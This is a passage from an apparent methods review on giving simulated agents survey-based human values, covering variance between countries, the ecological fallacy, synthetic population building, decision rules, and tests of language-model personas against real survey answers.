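To see what such a figure means for two people, suppose that 10 per cent of the variation in some value lies between countries, and set the overall standard deviation at 1. Country averages then have a standard deviation of √0.10 ≈ 0.32, and residents vary around their own country's average with a standard deviation of √0.90 ≈ 0.95. If one country is 0.32 above the overall average and another is 0.32 below it, their averages are 0.63 apart. The difference between a random person from each has a standard deviation of √(0.90 + 0.90) ≈ 1.34. With normally distributed scores:

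chance that the person from the higher country scores higher = Φ(0.63 ÷ 1.34) ≈ 68%

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point. A coin toss would be right 50 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 59 per cent for the item about adventure and 72 per cent for the item about having a good time.

The true percentages could be higher or lower than those in the table. Random error in people's answers counts as variation within countries, so it lowers the percentages. If a third of that variation were error, the 10 per cent in the example would become 10 ÷ (10 + 60) ≈ 14 per cent. But differences in translation and answering style count as variation between countries, which makes countries look more different than they are.

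Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached a similar conclusion using three questionnaires, which covered students and teachers in 67 countries and representative samples from 19 European countries and from 62 countries in the WVS. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. In the ESS data, for example, people rate the portrait of someone loyal to friends 2.2 points higher on average than that of someone who wants to be rich. Country averages typically differ from the overall average by only 0.3 points on loyalty and 0.5 on wealth, so people in nearly every country will, on average, rate loyalty above wealth.

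Fischer and Schwartz find that conformity is the only value that looks like a good measure of a shared national culture. The two conformity items in the table don't stand out from the others, perhaps because the ESS countries differ less in how much they value conformity than the wider sets of countries that Fischer and Schwartz also studied.

A figure of 8 or 10 per cent is hard to judge without a comparison. *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* compares values with personality, because few people would argue that culture determines personality. Among 144,857 workers from 31 language groups, language group explained 7 to 17 per cent of the variation in values and 3 to 12 per cent of the variation in personality. The difference was not statistically significant.

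Nationality is a better guide to a person's position on the Inglehart-Welzel map, where country averages are often one or two standard deviations apart. When the gap is one standard deviation, a random person from the higher-scoring country outscores a random person from the lower-scoring one about 76 per cent of the time. When it is two, this rises to about 92 per cent. Inglehart and Welzel built their axes from country averages, which helps explain why the axes separate countries well.

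In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) defend nations as real cultural units despite the low percentages. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so it should not be judged by how well it accounts for individual differences. Averaging over many people removes the noise in individual answers and leaves the nation's central tendency. They compare this tendency to a gravitational field, which pulls residents towards a centre while other forces also act on them.

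This is a good argument for comparing nations, and nothing in the table contradicts it. A shared influence can shift everyone's values slightly in the same direction and still leave them far apart. But averaging removes real differences between residents along with the noise, and a modeller needs those differences to know which residents would oppose a curfew. Dülmer and colleagues mention the alternative of describing a culture by the distribution of its members' values. This description is more useful for building a population, because the modeller has to reproduce the distribution anyway.

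### The ecological fallacy

Country averages can also mislead a modeller about which values go together in one person. Dülmer and colleagues found a correlation of .91 between two of Schwartz's country orientations, embeddedness and a merged hierarchy-mastery orientation. Countries with higher average questionnaire scores for the importance of tradition, conformity and security also tend to have higher average scores for the importance of wealth, admiration and success.

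The ecological fallacy is inferring a relation between individuals from a relation between group averages. Concluding from such averages that traditional people tend to be ambitious would be an example. GESIS's figures on age suggest the opposite, since older Europeans care more about tradition than younger ones do but less about achievement.

The two levels can differ this much because differences between countries make up so little of the total variation. If 10 per cent of the variation in each of two values lies between countries, then:

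correlation among all individuals = 0.10 × correlation between countries + 0.90 × correlation within countries

Suppose tradition and ambition correlate at −.20 within every country and at .91 between countries. The between-country part contributes 0.09 to the correlation among all individuals and the within-country part contributes −0.18, so the overall correlation is still negative, at −.09. A modeller who used the .91 to generate agents would fill the city with people who value both tradition and ambition highly, although such people are probably rarer in the real population than they would be if the two values were unrelated.

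Part of the .91 may also come from answering styles. Dülmer and colleagues analysed uncentred answers, so both orientations will look stronger in a country where people readily call any portrait "like me".

### Do people fall into value types?

Many people's leading value is hard to identify. This is a problem for a modeller who sorts agents into a few types, such as people who mainly want security and people who mainly want success, although types would be simpler than ten scores per agent and easy to write into a persona. Most PVQ-21 values have only two items, so scores move in half-point steps and the top two will often tie. Measurement error can also reverse the order of two values. Suppose two values each have a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of .80, and a woman's true score is a quarter of a point higher on the first. The typical error in the difference between her two measured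 scores is √(0.20 + 0.20) ≈ 0.63, so the questionnaire will put the values in the wrong order about 35 per cent of the time.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for types in a much larger dataset, the seventh wave of the WVS, with roughly 95,000 respondents. It gave each respondent ten scores named after Schwartz's values and used a clustering method to group people with similar profiles.

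| Type | Share of respondents | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | High stimulation and self-direction |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | Low on all ten values |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | High power, stimulation near zero |
| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | High power and self-direction |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | Very high stimulation, power and self-direction |

The seventh wave did not include Schwartz's portraits, so Zhang and colleagues derived the scores from other questions. They asked five language models which of the ten values each WVS question reflected, and kept the labels most models chose. They then converted each answer to a number between 0 and 1, and averaged the numbers for each value.

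This procedure doesn't produce Schwartz scores in the usual sense. One WVS question asks how important friends are in the respondent's life. All five models labelled it as stimulation and conformity, and Zhang and colleagues treat this agreement as a sign of high confidence. But benevolence seems to be the obvious choice. Stimulation and conformity are also supposed to conflict, yet a respondent who says friends are very important gets a higher score on both. Five models that learned from similar text may well share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the label is right.

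Zhang and colleagues also don't describe centring the scores, so the second-largest type, which scores low on every value, may partly consist of people who use the answer scales differently. Their text describes the Curious Idealists as high in stimulation and self-direction, but the accompanying table lists power, universalism and conformity as that type's leading values.

Even with better scores, finding five clusters would not show that there are five kinds of people. A clustering method will divide continuous data into as many groups as the researcher asks for, and Zhang and colleagues describe the human population as densely connected. They chose five by inspecting the hierarchy of clusters and checking how well the groups separated. The types might help summarise how countries differ, but a modeller shouldn't assign them to agents as Schwartz values. Someone could test the procedure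 by comparing the labelled scores with the real ones from the fifth and sixth waves, in which respondents did answer Schwartz portraits.

### From values to a vote

How well does a good value score for one person predict what that person does? Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen (2024), in *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries*, studied voting, a decision that many simulations include. For 20,464 voters from the 2014 ESS, they looked up how political scientists had rated the party each person chose. The ratings placed parties on an economic scale from left to right, and on a cultural scale from parties that favour wider personal freedoms to parties that favour tradition and a national way of life. A third rating measured how much each party campaigned against the elite.

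The table shows how much of the variation in these ratings, among voters in the same country, all ten values together explained.

| Position of the chosen party | All voters | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural scale | 8% | 5% | 13% |
| Economic scale | 4% | 3% | 10% |
| Opposition to the elite | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Eight per cent corresponds to a correlation of √0.08 ≈ .28. If we pick two voters at random from the same country, the one with more traditional values will have chosen the more traditional party about 59 per cent of the time, assuming roughly normal distributions. Among voters with a degree, it is about 62 per cent.

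Voting is still one of the behaviours that values predict best. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen cite a review by Jan Cieciuch that found values tend to correlate weakly with behaviour, especially with single acts. They also cite a study by Ewa Skimina and colleagues of more than two hundred self-reported behaviours, including hobbies, spending and helping others. Only religious behaviours, such as praying, were as closely related to values as voting was.

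Studies that rely on self-reports probably overstate the relation. Someone who says he resembles an adventurous person and then says he does risky things for the thrill has more or less answered the same question twice. Any illusions he has about himself will affect both answers. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen partly avoid this problem, because voters only named a party and experts judged what it stood for. Direct observation or reports from friends would also help, though friends may share some of his illusions.

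### Why the relation is weak

Values can only predict behaviour when people have a real choice and behave differently from one another. If nearly everyone at a workplace follows the dress code, their conformity scores can't predict who does. Some acts, such as taking the same route to work, are habits that people rarely reconsider. A man who cares deeply about nature may still drive because his village has no bus. The need for a real choice fits Miles's finding in the ESS booklet that values predict more behaviour in countries with greater personal freedom.

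A secret ballot removes many of these obstacles, but values are still only modestly related to votes. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen mention other influences, such as party loyalty and how familiar and good-looking the candidates are. Voters also need to know what the parties stand for, which Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen tentatively suggest is why the correlation is higher among people with a degree. Alternatively, graduates may answer the values questionnaire more consistently, which would raise the correlation even if their values influenced their votes no more than other people's did.

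What the parties talk about also matters. Among voters for parties that gave cultural issues a lot of attention, a one-point higher security score went with a party 0.39 standard deviations closer to the traditional end of the cultural scale. Where parties gave these issues little attention, the relation was close to zero and slightly reversed, at −0.09. Similarly, a resident's concern for security may have little effect on her view of a curfew if the city presents it as a way to reduce noise.

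The direction of a relation can also change between regions. People who valued tradition tended to vote for parties on the economic right in Western Europe and on the economic left in post-communist countries. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen suggest that conservative voters in post-communist countries may want to preserve a past with more redistribution. A formula estimated in France could therefore move Polish agents' votes in the wrong direction even if their tradition scores were perfectly accurate.

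Finally, a correlation doesn't show that the values came first. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen describe a voter who picks a party because the leader has a nice voice, notices that it campaigns for environmental rules, and gradually comes to care about nature. A simulation in which values affect votes but not the reverse couldn't reproduce this change.

Predictions improve when the modeller looks at a pattern of behaviour instead of one act. Suppose a value correlates at .15 with each of ten acts, such as ten opportunities to help a neighbour, and the acts correlate at .20 with one another. The value's correlation with the average of all ten is:

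(10 × .15) ÷ √(10 + 90 × .20) ≈ .28

Chance events, like being away when the neighbour needs help, partly cancel out over ten occasions. A value score is therefore better at predicting how helpful an agent is over a year than what it does on a particular evening.

### How long does a score stay accurate?

In the German panel that tested the 17-item questionnaire, people's scores on the four higher-order values correlated at .65 to .69 with their scores a year later. Some of the change must be measurement error. If the reliability was .75, for example, the underlying values correlated at about .89 (.67 ÷ .75).

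The implications for a longer simulation depend on how people change. If each year's change adds to the last and is unrelated to it, a correlation of .89 after one year falls to about .56 after five years and .31 after ten. But if people fluctuate around a fixed personal level, the correlation stays at .89 however long we wait. We can't tell which case holds from a single one-year interval, and the truth is probably in between.

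The priorities of Inglehart's birth cohorts stayed much the same for over three decades, but a cohort's average can stay constant while its members' values change. Inferring that individuals are stable because their cohort is would be another ecological fallacy. It seems reasonable to keep each agent's values fixed in a simulation that covers a few months. If the simulation covers decades, a modeller should also run a version in which individual agents' values drift while the distribution stays the same, and see whether the results differ.

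### Predicting persons and groups

A correlation of .28 is nearly useless for predicting one person's vote. It reduces the typical error in predicting the cultural position of the party someone chose by only 4 per cent, compared with guessing the average for everyone.

The same correlation can matter a great deal for groups. If we rank voters by how strongly their values point towards traditional parties, about 66 per cent of the top fifth will have chosen a party on the traditional side of the midpoint that divides voters in half, compared with 34 per cent of the bottom fifth. In a district of 10,000 voters whose values lean towards tradition by half a standard deviation on average, about 56 per cent should choose a party on the traditional side, compared with 50 per cent in an average district. The uncertainty from chance alone is only about half a percentage point, and a six-point difference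 would decide many referendums. This prediction assumes that living in the district has no effect of its own on how people vote, so the modeller should check it against real district results where these exist.

To get such group results right, the agents must follow their values as loosely as people do. If values explain 8 per cent of the variation, and all quantities have a standard deviation of 1, the rule for an agent's vote should look like this:

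position of chosen party = 0.28 × value score + 0.96 × other influences

The value score here is the combination of the ten values that best predicts the vote. Without the second term, the rule would make every agent with traditional values vote for a traditional party, and the simulated city would be far more divided by values than any real city.

The modeller can draw the second term at random but should not redraw it at every election. Party loyalty and family background last for years, so redrawing would make agents switch parties much more often than real voters do. Relatives and neighbours also share some of these influences, so a model that draws the term independently for each agent will underestimate how much people on the same street vote alike.

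## How are survey values assigned to agents in rule-based simulations?

Modellers assign survey values to rule-based agents in three main ways. They give every agent its group's average, copy whole survey respondents, or draw values from a statistical model that accounts for characteristics such as age, sex and education. Copying respondents best preserves the links between a person's values, opinions and circumstances. A statistical model is more useful when no single survey contains all the data the modeller needs. With any method, modellers also have to decide how strongly a value affects what an agent does, which survey scores alone don't determine.

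### Group averages

The simplest method sets agents' values from group averages, so it doesn't require data on individuals. In its strictest version, all agents in a group are identical. Kreulen, de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *How Culture Influences Individual Behavior During a Pandemic*, used a looser version to add culture to ASSOCC, a simulation of a town of about 1,000 people during COVID-19. They grouped 65 countries into blocs and used the countries' scores on Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions to calculate an average for each Schwartz value in each bloc. A higher individualism score, for example, raises self-direction and lowers conformity and tradition. They then let agents' values vary around the average with a standard deviation of 7.5, which they judged neither too narrow nor too wide.

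In European surveys, roughly 90 per cent of the variation in values lies within countries. If the same were true in the simulation, where the standard deviation within cultures is 7.5, the cultures' averages would have a standard deviation of only 7.5 × √(0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 2.5. If the simulated averages vary more than that, the simulation exaggerates the differences between cultures. Averages also don't show which residents hold which values. Kreulen and colleagues adjust for age and keep neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle similar, but this doesn't link agents' values to their education, income or opinions.

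### Copies of respondents

A modeller can instead treat each respondent as a template and make enough copies to match the census. The usual technique, iterative proportional fitting, adjusts the respondents' weights until their totals match the census for age, then for sex, then for education. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the previous ones, so the cycle repeats until all the totals fit. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) describes using this technique to turn health-survey records into 4.4 million residents of Colorado, with separate weights for each census tract. *A General Framework to Forecast the Adoption of Novel Products* (2021) uses a related technique to expand 1,495 respondents in Nashville into 421,223 households, or about 282 per respondent.

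Copying a respondent's answers keeps every link between them, including links the modeller never thought of. But 282 copies of a person contain no more information than one, and an unusual respondent becomes hundreds of identical agents. The method also assumes that people with the same age, income and other matched attributes have the same mix of values in every neighbourhood.

### Draws from a statistical model

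The third method is to estimate how likely each score is for people with given characteristics, then draw each agent's score from those probabilities. This can produce realistic combinations that no respondent had, and it can combine several data sources. However, it keeps only the links between variables that the statistical model includes.

Suppose 100 residents have the same age, sex and education. The table shows what happens if the modeller draws their concern for security and their view of a curfew separately.

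| | Supports curfew | Opposes curfew |
|---|---|---|
| Real residents: security important | 40 | 10 |
| Real residents: security unimportant | 10 | 40 |
| Separate draws: security important | 25 | 25 |
| Separate draws: security unimportant | 25 | 25 |

In both the real and simulated populations, 50 people care about security and 50 support the curfew, so comparing the totals would not reveal the error. But the correlation between the two is .60 in the real population and 0 in the simulated one. A campaign that could persuade only curfew opponents who care about security could win over up to 10 people in the real population and 25 in the simulated one.

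When a modeller draws agents' values and opinions separately from demographics, the two remain partly correlated across the population because both depend on demographics. In GESIS's European data, tradition correlates at .32 with age. Suppose support for closing shops on Sundays correlates at .30 with age and .40 with tradition. If the modeller draws tradition and support separately from age alone, and the relations are linear, the correlation between them falls from .40 to .32 × .30 ≈ .10. Using more demographics would restore some of the correlation, but not the part that comes from differences between demographically similar people. To preserve that part, the modeller has to draw the opinion from the value as well, or give each agent all the answers of one respondent with similar demographics.

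Keeping these links probably matters more than using a better algorithm. *A Generative Framework for the Creation of Multi-Attribute Geographically-Explicit Synthetic Population* (2026) reports that a new generative model had only 6.3 per cent less error than either proportional fitting or duplicating individuals. That comparison used demographic attributes, which are much better documented than values.

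### The Barcelona population

Aguilera and colleagues used the third method to design a population for the Barcelona area. They intended it for a simulation of aporophobia, which is discrimination against poor people. The agents are aged 15 to 74, and each has more than 70 attributes. No single source had all the attributes, so the team combined five sources.

| Source | Year | People covered | Main contribution |
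|---|---|---|---|
| OpenData, the city's statistics | 2022 | 1,600,000 | Demographic totals by neighbourhood |
| IPUMS, census records | 2011 | 120,000 | Linked personal and household attributes |
| Fundació Bofill panel | 2012 | 1,500 | Friends and their characteristics |
| Barcelona values survey | 2021 | 1,300 | Values and opinions, by district |
| Catalonia values survey | 2023 | 3,100 | Values and opinions for the region |

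Aguilera and colleagues place the values in what they call the motivational layer. It contains a post-materialism score from 1 to 7 and agreement with each of Schwartz's ten values from 1 to 5, along with political ideology, opinions, trust in institutions and priorities in life. The PVQ-21, which the ESS uses, has six answers per item, so a decision formula estimated on ESS scores would not fit these agents without conversion. Aguilera and colleagues don't mention centring the scores.

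They linked the attributes with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each attribute to those that depend on it, plus a table of probabilities for each attribute. If an arrow runs from having children at home to hedonism, for example, the table for hedonism gives the chance of each score for people with and without children. To create an agent, the computer randomly draws values for the attributes at the start of the arrows, then follows the arrows to draw the rest. The technique is still in use. *A Bayesian Framework for Evaluating Scenario Compatibility in Generative Population Synthesis* (2026) applies it to Swedish data alongside a neural network.

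Aguilera and colleagues merge their sources in five steps:

1. Find the core attributes, which are those that all the sources share, such as age, gender and nationality.
2. Choose the richest source. For the network based on individual records, this was the census, because it was by far the largest.
3. Estimate the arrows and probabilities among the core attributes from that source, and fix them.
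4. Add the other sources' attributes, and delete any new arrow that leads into a core attribute.
5. Estimate the probabilities for the added attributes from the source that contains them.

This procedure prevents a survey of 1,300 people from distorting the city's age structure. But it links non-core attributes from different sources only through the core attributes. The agents' friends come from the 2012 panel and their values from the 2021 survey, so if people in Barcelona choose friends who share their values, the procedure loses most of that pattern. This could matter a good deal in a simulation of how opinions spread.

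They built two networks. For the first, a search algorithm looked for the arrows that best fitted the individual records. For the second, Aguilera and colleagues drew the arrows themselves, mainly from the core attributes to everything else, which let them use the city's more recent totals. The links that the algorithm found include:

- from parents' ideology to a person's own ideology
- from nationality to religion and to opinions about political independence
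- from employment status to satisfaction with work and finances
- from age to the importance of work
- from children in the household to hedonism, trust in people and the importance of family

Aguilera and colleagues note that these links match their expectations and take this as a sign that the network works correctly. This is weak evidence, since a network with plausible links can still have wrong probabilities or missing arrows. They also describe the arrows as causal, which a single survey can't establish.

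### Fewer than four people per cell

Ten districts, six age groups, two sexes and three nationality groups give 10 × 6 × 2 × 3 = 360 kinds of resident. The Barcelona values survey therefore has an average of 1,300 ÷ 360 ≈ 3.6 respondents of each kind, and probably none for many of the rarer kinds. If a value has a standard deviation of 1, an average based on 3.6 people has a typical error of about 0.5. Adding three levels of education would leave an average of 1.2 respondents of each kind.

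A Bayesian network avoids this problem by leaving out arrows. If hedonism depended only on whether there are children at home, the network could estimate it from hundreds of respondents per group. But it would then treat childless 20-year-olds and childless 60-year-olds as equally keen on pleasure, although older Europeans generally value it less. With so few respondents, a search algorithm may omit a real link because the evidence for it is too weak. In the network that Aguilera and colleagues drew by hand, by contrast, all the core attributes influence every value, so each combination of attributes again has very few respondents.

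To check single attributes, Aguilera and colleagues propose the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much the synthetic distribution would have to change to match the original. If 10 per cent of agents scored one point too high on hedonism and the rest were right, the distance would be 0.1. To check combinations of attributes, they would compare how often each combination occurs in the synthetic and original data. They left both checks to future work, although they were also relying on them to show that mixing data from 2011 to 2023 does no harm. Even a perfect match could not confirm the relation between friends and values, because those attributes come from different sources.

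*Agent-based Modeling for Policy-Making in Inequity Contexts* describes a 2025 sequel that again uses Bayesian networks to combine values and needs with demographics. The simulations have been slower to use such data. In *Barriers to Healthcare*, Aguilera, Curto and Osman (2025) simulated a rule that requires homeless people in Barcelona to register as residents before they can use primary healthcare. The simulation had only two agents. The registered agent needed two actions to recover and the unregistered one seven, a difference caused by the rule, not by values. Aguilera and colleagues plan to add motivational attributes when they simulate more people, using a survey of homeless people, whom general values surveys leave out.

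### Workers copied from the European Social Survey

In *A Matter of Values*, Czupryna and Schaff (2024) created agents by copying survey respondents, to study whether values help explain differences in economic output. From the ninth ESS round, they selected 22,125 people in 26 countries who lived mainly on their pay. Each agent has one respondent's education and centred scores on the four higher-order values. The number of copies of each respondent depends on that person's survey weight. The file of agents, *populations.csv*, has 77,920 rows, about 3,000 per country. Czupryna and Schaff placed the agents at random within each country because they had no data on where people with particular values live.

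In each of 100 steps, an agent either runs a project or joins a neighbour's. Larger projects produce more per unit of effort, and members share the output in proportion to the effort they put in. An agent's chance of deciding to run a project is a weighted average of four probabilities, one for each higher-order value:

chance = 0.182 × self-enhancement weight + 0.106 × openness weight + 0.080 × self-transcendence weight + 0.056 × conservation weight

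The weights depend only on how the agent ranks the four values. The top-ranked value gets 8/15, the second 4/15, the third 2/15 and the last 1/15. An agent that ranks them in the order of the formula has a 14 per cent chance of running a project, while one that ranks them in reverse has an 8 per cent chance.

The order of the four probabilities comes from the ESS, in which people with higher self-enhancement and openness scores were more likely to supervise more than ten others, and people with higher self-transcendence and conservation scores were less likely to. Czupryna and Schaff calibrated the sizes of the probabilities by trying 800 sets of numbers with four ways of weighting the values and choosing the combination that best reproduced the correlations between values and individual income.

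They then compared countries, which they had not done during calibration. The table shows how a country's average score on each value correlates with its output, which the real figures measure as GDP per worker.

| Higher-order value | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | −.65 | −.38 |
| Self-transcendence | .65 | .48 |
| Openness to change | .45 | .43 |
| Conservation | −.41 | −.50 |

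Individuals who value self-enhancement more tend to earn slightly more, both in the simulation and in the ESS, but countries that value it more produce less. Czupryna and Schaff suggest that self-enhancement reduces cooperation in the simulation. One value could therefore have opposite effects on individuals and countries, but there is limited evidence that this mechanism explains real differences between countries. Simulated output correlated at .40 with real GDP per worker across only 26 countries, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost 0 to about .68. Average value scores are also not fully comparable between countries.

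In one experiment, Czupryna and Schaff raised every agent's conservation score and output increased, even though more conservative countries produce less both in reality and in the unmodified simulation. They suggest education as a possible reason. Conservative respondents tend to have less schooling, and the agents copied from them inherit this, but agents whose conservation score rises during the experiment keep the schooling they had. Copying respondents preserves the links between attributes only until the modeller changes one, so a modeller simulating a shift in values has to decide what else would change with it.

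### Three ways a value can enter a decision

The simplest decision rule gives each value a weight in a utility function, which scores the available options so that the agent can choose the best. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, tested such rules on the ultimatum game. One player demands a share of 1,000 units of money, and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. Mercuur and colleagues assumed that only wealth and fairness matter:

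wealth satisfaction = own share ÷ 1,000

fairness satisfaction = 1 − (distance of own share from 500 ÷ 500)

Suppose an agent multiplies each satisfaction by the importance of that value and adds the results. Each unit it demands above 500 adds 0.001 to its wealth satisfaction and takes 0.002 from its fairness satisfaction. It will therefore demand everything if wealth is more than twice as important to it as fairness, and exactly half if it is less. Real players demanded 562 on average, with many different amounts in between. Mercuur and colleagues got closer to this with a different formula, given here without a small constant:

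utility = −(wealth importance ÷ wealth satisfaction) − (fairness importance ÷ fairness satisfaction)

An agent that finds both values equally important demands 500 under the first rule and about 586 under the second, so the choice of formula can change an agent's behaviour even when its values stay the same.

A fixed utility function makes an agent choose the same thing every time it faces the same options. Heidari, Jensen and Dignum, in *Simulations with Values*, avoid this by giving the agent a "water tank" for each value, which drains by 5 points per step and refills when the agent does something that serves the value. The agent attends to the value with the largest percentage shortfall:

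shortfall = (importance − current level) ÷ importance × 100

gain from an action = (100 − importance) × size of the action's effect

An agent might have an importance of 70 for universalism and 30 for power, with both tanks at 30. The shortfall is then 57 per cent for universalism and zero for power, so the agent acts for universalism, for example by donating to the village council. If the size of the effect is 0.5, this adds 15 points to the universalism tank, while an action for power would add 35 to the power tank. To keep both tanks steady, the agent has to act for universalism every three steps and for power every seven, so it serves all its values from time to time, as people do.

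In the model by Kreulen and colleagues, values influence agents' needs, and needs drive their actions. The needs include food, leisure and compliance with rules, and they empty and refill. An agent's values determine the weights of its psychological needs, while physical needs have the same weights for every agent. For example, conformity, tradition and security give the need for compliance more weight. Agents broke pandemic rules most often in individualist, progressive and egalitarian cultures. This result follows partly from the model's assumption that individualism and egalitarianism lower conformity. Kreulen and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not as an explanation or prediction.

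Norms can also override values. Some of Mercuur and colleagues' agents ignore their values and do what they think others expect, judging by the demands they have seen people make, accept or reject. Values stay fixed, so agents guided only by values couldn't reproduce the way human players changed their behaviour over ten rounds. Groups of 32 agents that included about ten norm-followers came closer, though no mixture matched people completely. The Barcelona simulation in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (2024) overrides the agents' priorities more directly, by fixing certain duties at certain times of day. A modeller could impose a curfew the same way, by removing the option of going out, but then values couldn't affect compliance. If compliance is instead one need among several, some agents will break the curfew.

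### Can survey scores set the weights?

A survey score shows how important a value is to someone, but not how much money, comfort or time they would give up for it. In Heidari and colleagues' model, importance determines how often an agent acts on a value. Raising importance from 30 to 60 makes the agent act 1.75 times as often, while raising it from 60 to 90 makes it act four times as often. The PVQ-21 doesn't measure how often people act on their values, so a respondent's answers can't show whether either ratio is right.

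Heidari and colleagues' version of Schwartz's circle would also exclude many real people. With their preferred settings, the importance scores of two opposite values must total between 90 and 110. A respondent who averages 5 out of 6 on both universalism and power would score 80 on each after conversion to a 0–100 scale, and the total of 160 would break this rule. Schwartz's circle describes correlations across many people, and individuals can depart from it. Agents copied from respondents don't need such a rule because their profiles already include those people's value conflicts.

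Mercuur and colleagues set the weights from behaviour instead of a survey. They adjusted the average and spread of the agents' preference for wealth over fairness until the results matched human play. In the best version, agents demanded 561 on average and accepted 82 per cent of offers, compared with 562 and 81 per cent for people. But they adjusted two numbers to match two averages, so the close fit is weak evidence that the agents' values resemble those of the players.

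The best source for the weights is a survey that records both values and the behaviour in question. Czupryna and Schaff's regression, which controls for country, age and education, implies that one extra point of self-enhancement multiplies the odds of supervising more than ten people by e^0.249 ≈ 1.28. If 10 per cent of otherwise similar workers supervise that many people, about 12.5 per cent of those who score a point higher will. A modeller could use this relation directly instead of calibrating the probabilities to income. This approach would also be less sensitive to measurement error than the ranking rule, under which a tiny difference between a respondent's top two scores gives one value twice the weight of the other.

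Without such data, the modeller has a lot of freedom. In *A Matter of Values*, self-enhancement and openness push agents in the opposite direction from self-transcendence and conservation. *Schwartz human values and the economic performance* describes another model of values and output, in which self-enhancement and conservation increase work in the public sector, while openness and self-transcendence reduce it. Both groupings may be reasonable, since the models concern different decisions, but the modellers could not have used the value scores to choose between them.

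For an untried policy, such as a new curfew, the modeller could ask people who have filled in the PVQ-21 whether they would comply, and estimate each value's weight from their answers. People may not do what they say, so the modeller should also run the simulation with weaker and stronger weights. If the curfew works only when conformity has a very large effect on compliance, the result depends on an assumption that the survey can't support.

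## Do language-model agents given survey values answer as the real population does?

Agents given survey values match the real population's answers only partly. Their average answers are closer to the population's than those of agents given only demographics, but their answers vary too little, and they predict an individual respondent's answers poorly. It is also unclear whether they beat ordinary statistical methods, because the main study of value personas compared them only with other prompts.

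### Personas made of demographics

The simplest persona lists facts such as age, sex, education and country, and leaves the model to supply the opinions. Researchers call the use of a model's answers in place of a survey silicon sampling. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested it on 42 questions from the 2023/24 ESS about subjects such as trust, immigration, health and happiness. None came from Schwartz's questionnaire. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answered as 685 respondents from each of 30 countries.

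For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the simulated and real country averages. The table shows the median correlation across questions for Qwen and for two methods that use no language model.

| Basis of the prediction | Median correlation with real country averages |
|---|---|
| Persona with age and gender | −.03 |
| Persona with country, age and gender | .52 |
| Persona with country only | .52 |
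| Persona with 20 facts, including country | .44 |
| Real average of neighbouring countries | .55 |
| Region and GDP per head | .62 |

The country's name accounts for nearly all of the correlation. Adding education, occupation and income lowered it slightly, as did adding political views to a short persona. Wang concludes that the model applies a single expectation to each country's name and doesn't adjust it for the respondent's other characteristics. The experiment can't show whether that expectation comes from survey results or from stereotypes.

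The neighbouring countries' average ranked countries about as well as the model did, but predicted the actual levels far better. Its typical error was 5.6% of the length of the answer scale, compared with 18.0% for the model with the full persona. On a trust question scored from 0 to 10, that is about 0.6 points against 1.8.

Within countries, the model barely predicted how respondents' answers differed. The median correlation between simulated and real answers was at most .028, while a regression on five demographic facts reached .210. When Wang ran the same personas twice, 95 per cent of the variation between simulated people in the same country was random.

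Part of this failure came from the prompt, which gave the answer scale for most questions only as numbers. On 13 questions the numbers ran opposite to the wording (1 meant strong agreement, for example), and the model ranked the countries backwards on ten of them. Naming the two ends of the scale in words largely fixed this. On a set of 22 questions, it also raised the median correlation for individuals from .010 to .079, still far below .210. The ESS also codes the PVQ-21 in reverse, so a modeller who asks a language model to fill it in should spell out what each number means.

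Larger models might do better than these two, but the available results are not encouraging. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and found that its population averages were moderately accurate but its opinions varied too little. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared several models with a simple lookup based on demographics. On the US General Social Survey, the lookup predicted 58.9 per cent of individual answers correctly and a logistic regression predicted 62.2 per cent. No model beat the lookup. On WVS questions, all the models were less accurate than the lookup, by 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points.

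### Turning value answers into sentences

Values are closer than demographics to the opinions a modeller wants to predict, so they might make better personas. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tested this with the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample real WVS respondents from the country and take their answers to the ten questions.
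2. Replace each answer with a sentence beginning "You", which a language model has written in advance for every possible answer.
3. Put a respondent's ten sentences into a prompt and ask the model a different WVS question.
4. Record the probability the model gives to each possible answer, not just its top choice.
5. Average these probabilities over all the sampled respondents.

Each sentence has to convey one survey answer without suggesting others. For example, the sentence for someone who opposes homosexuality should not imply that the person is generally conservative. When Abels and colleagues left out the instruction to avoid such associations, the predictions became less accurate.

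The test covered 35 questions in ten countries. Nine lie at the edges of the map (Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan), and the tenth is the United Kingdom. The 12 models were versions of Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3, GPT 5.4 and Gemini, including Gemini 3 Flash. For comparison, the models also answered as a typical human, as a typical person from the country, and as people described by demographics.

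Error was the distance between the predicted and real country averages, as a share of the answer scale. Value personas had smaller errors than the other prompts for most combinations of model and country. The other prompts did relatively well for the United Kingdom but much worse for countries such as Ghana, where value personas reduced error the most.

Abels and colleagues also varied parts of the method to see what mattered:

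- Sentences worked much better than showing the model the same respondent's questions and answers as examples.
- Adding nationality helped demographic personas a lot but value personas only modestly.
- A small sample of respondents gave most of the improvement, and larger samples added little.
- It made no significant difference whether GPT 5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences.
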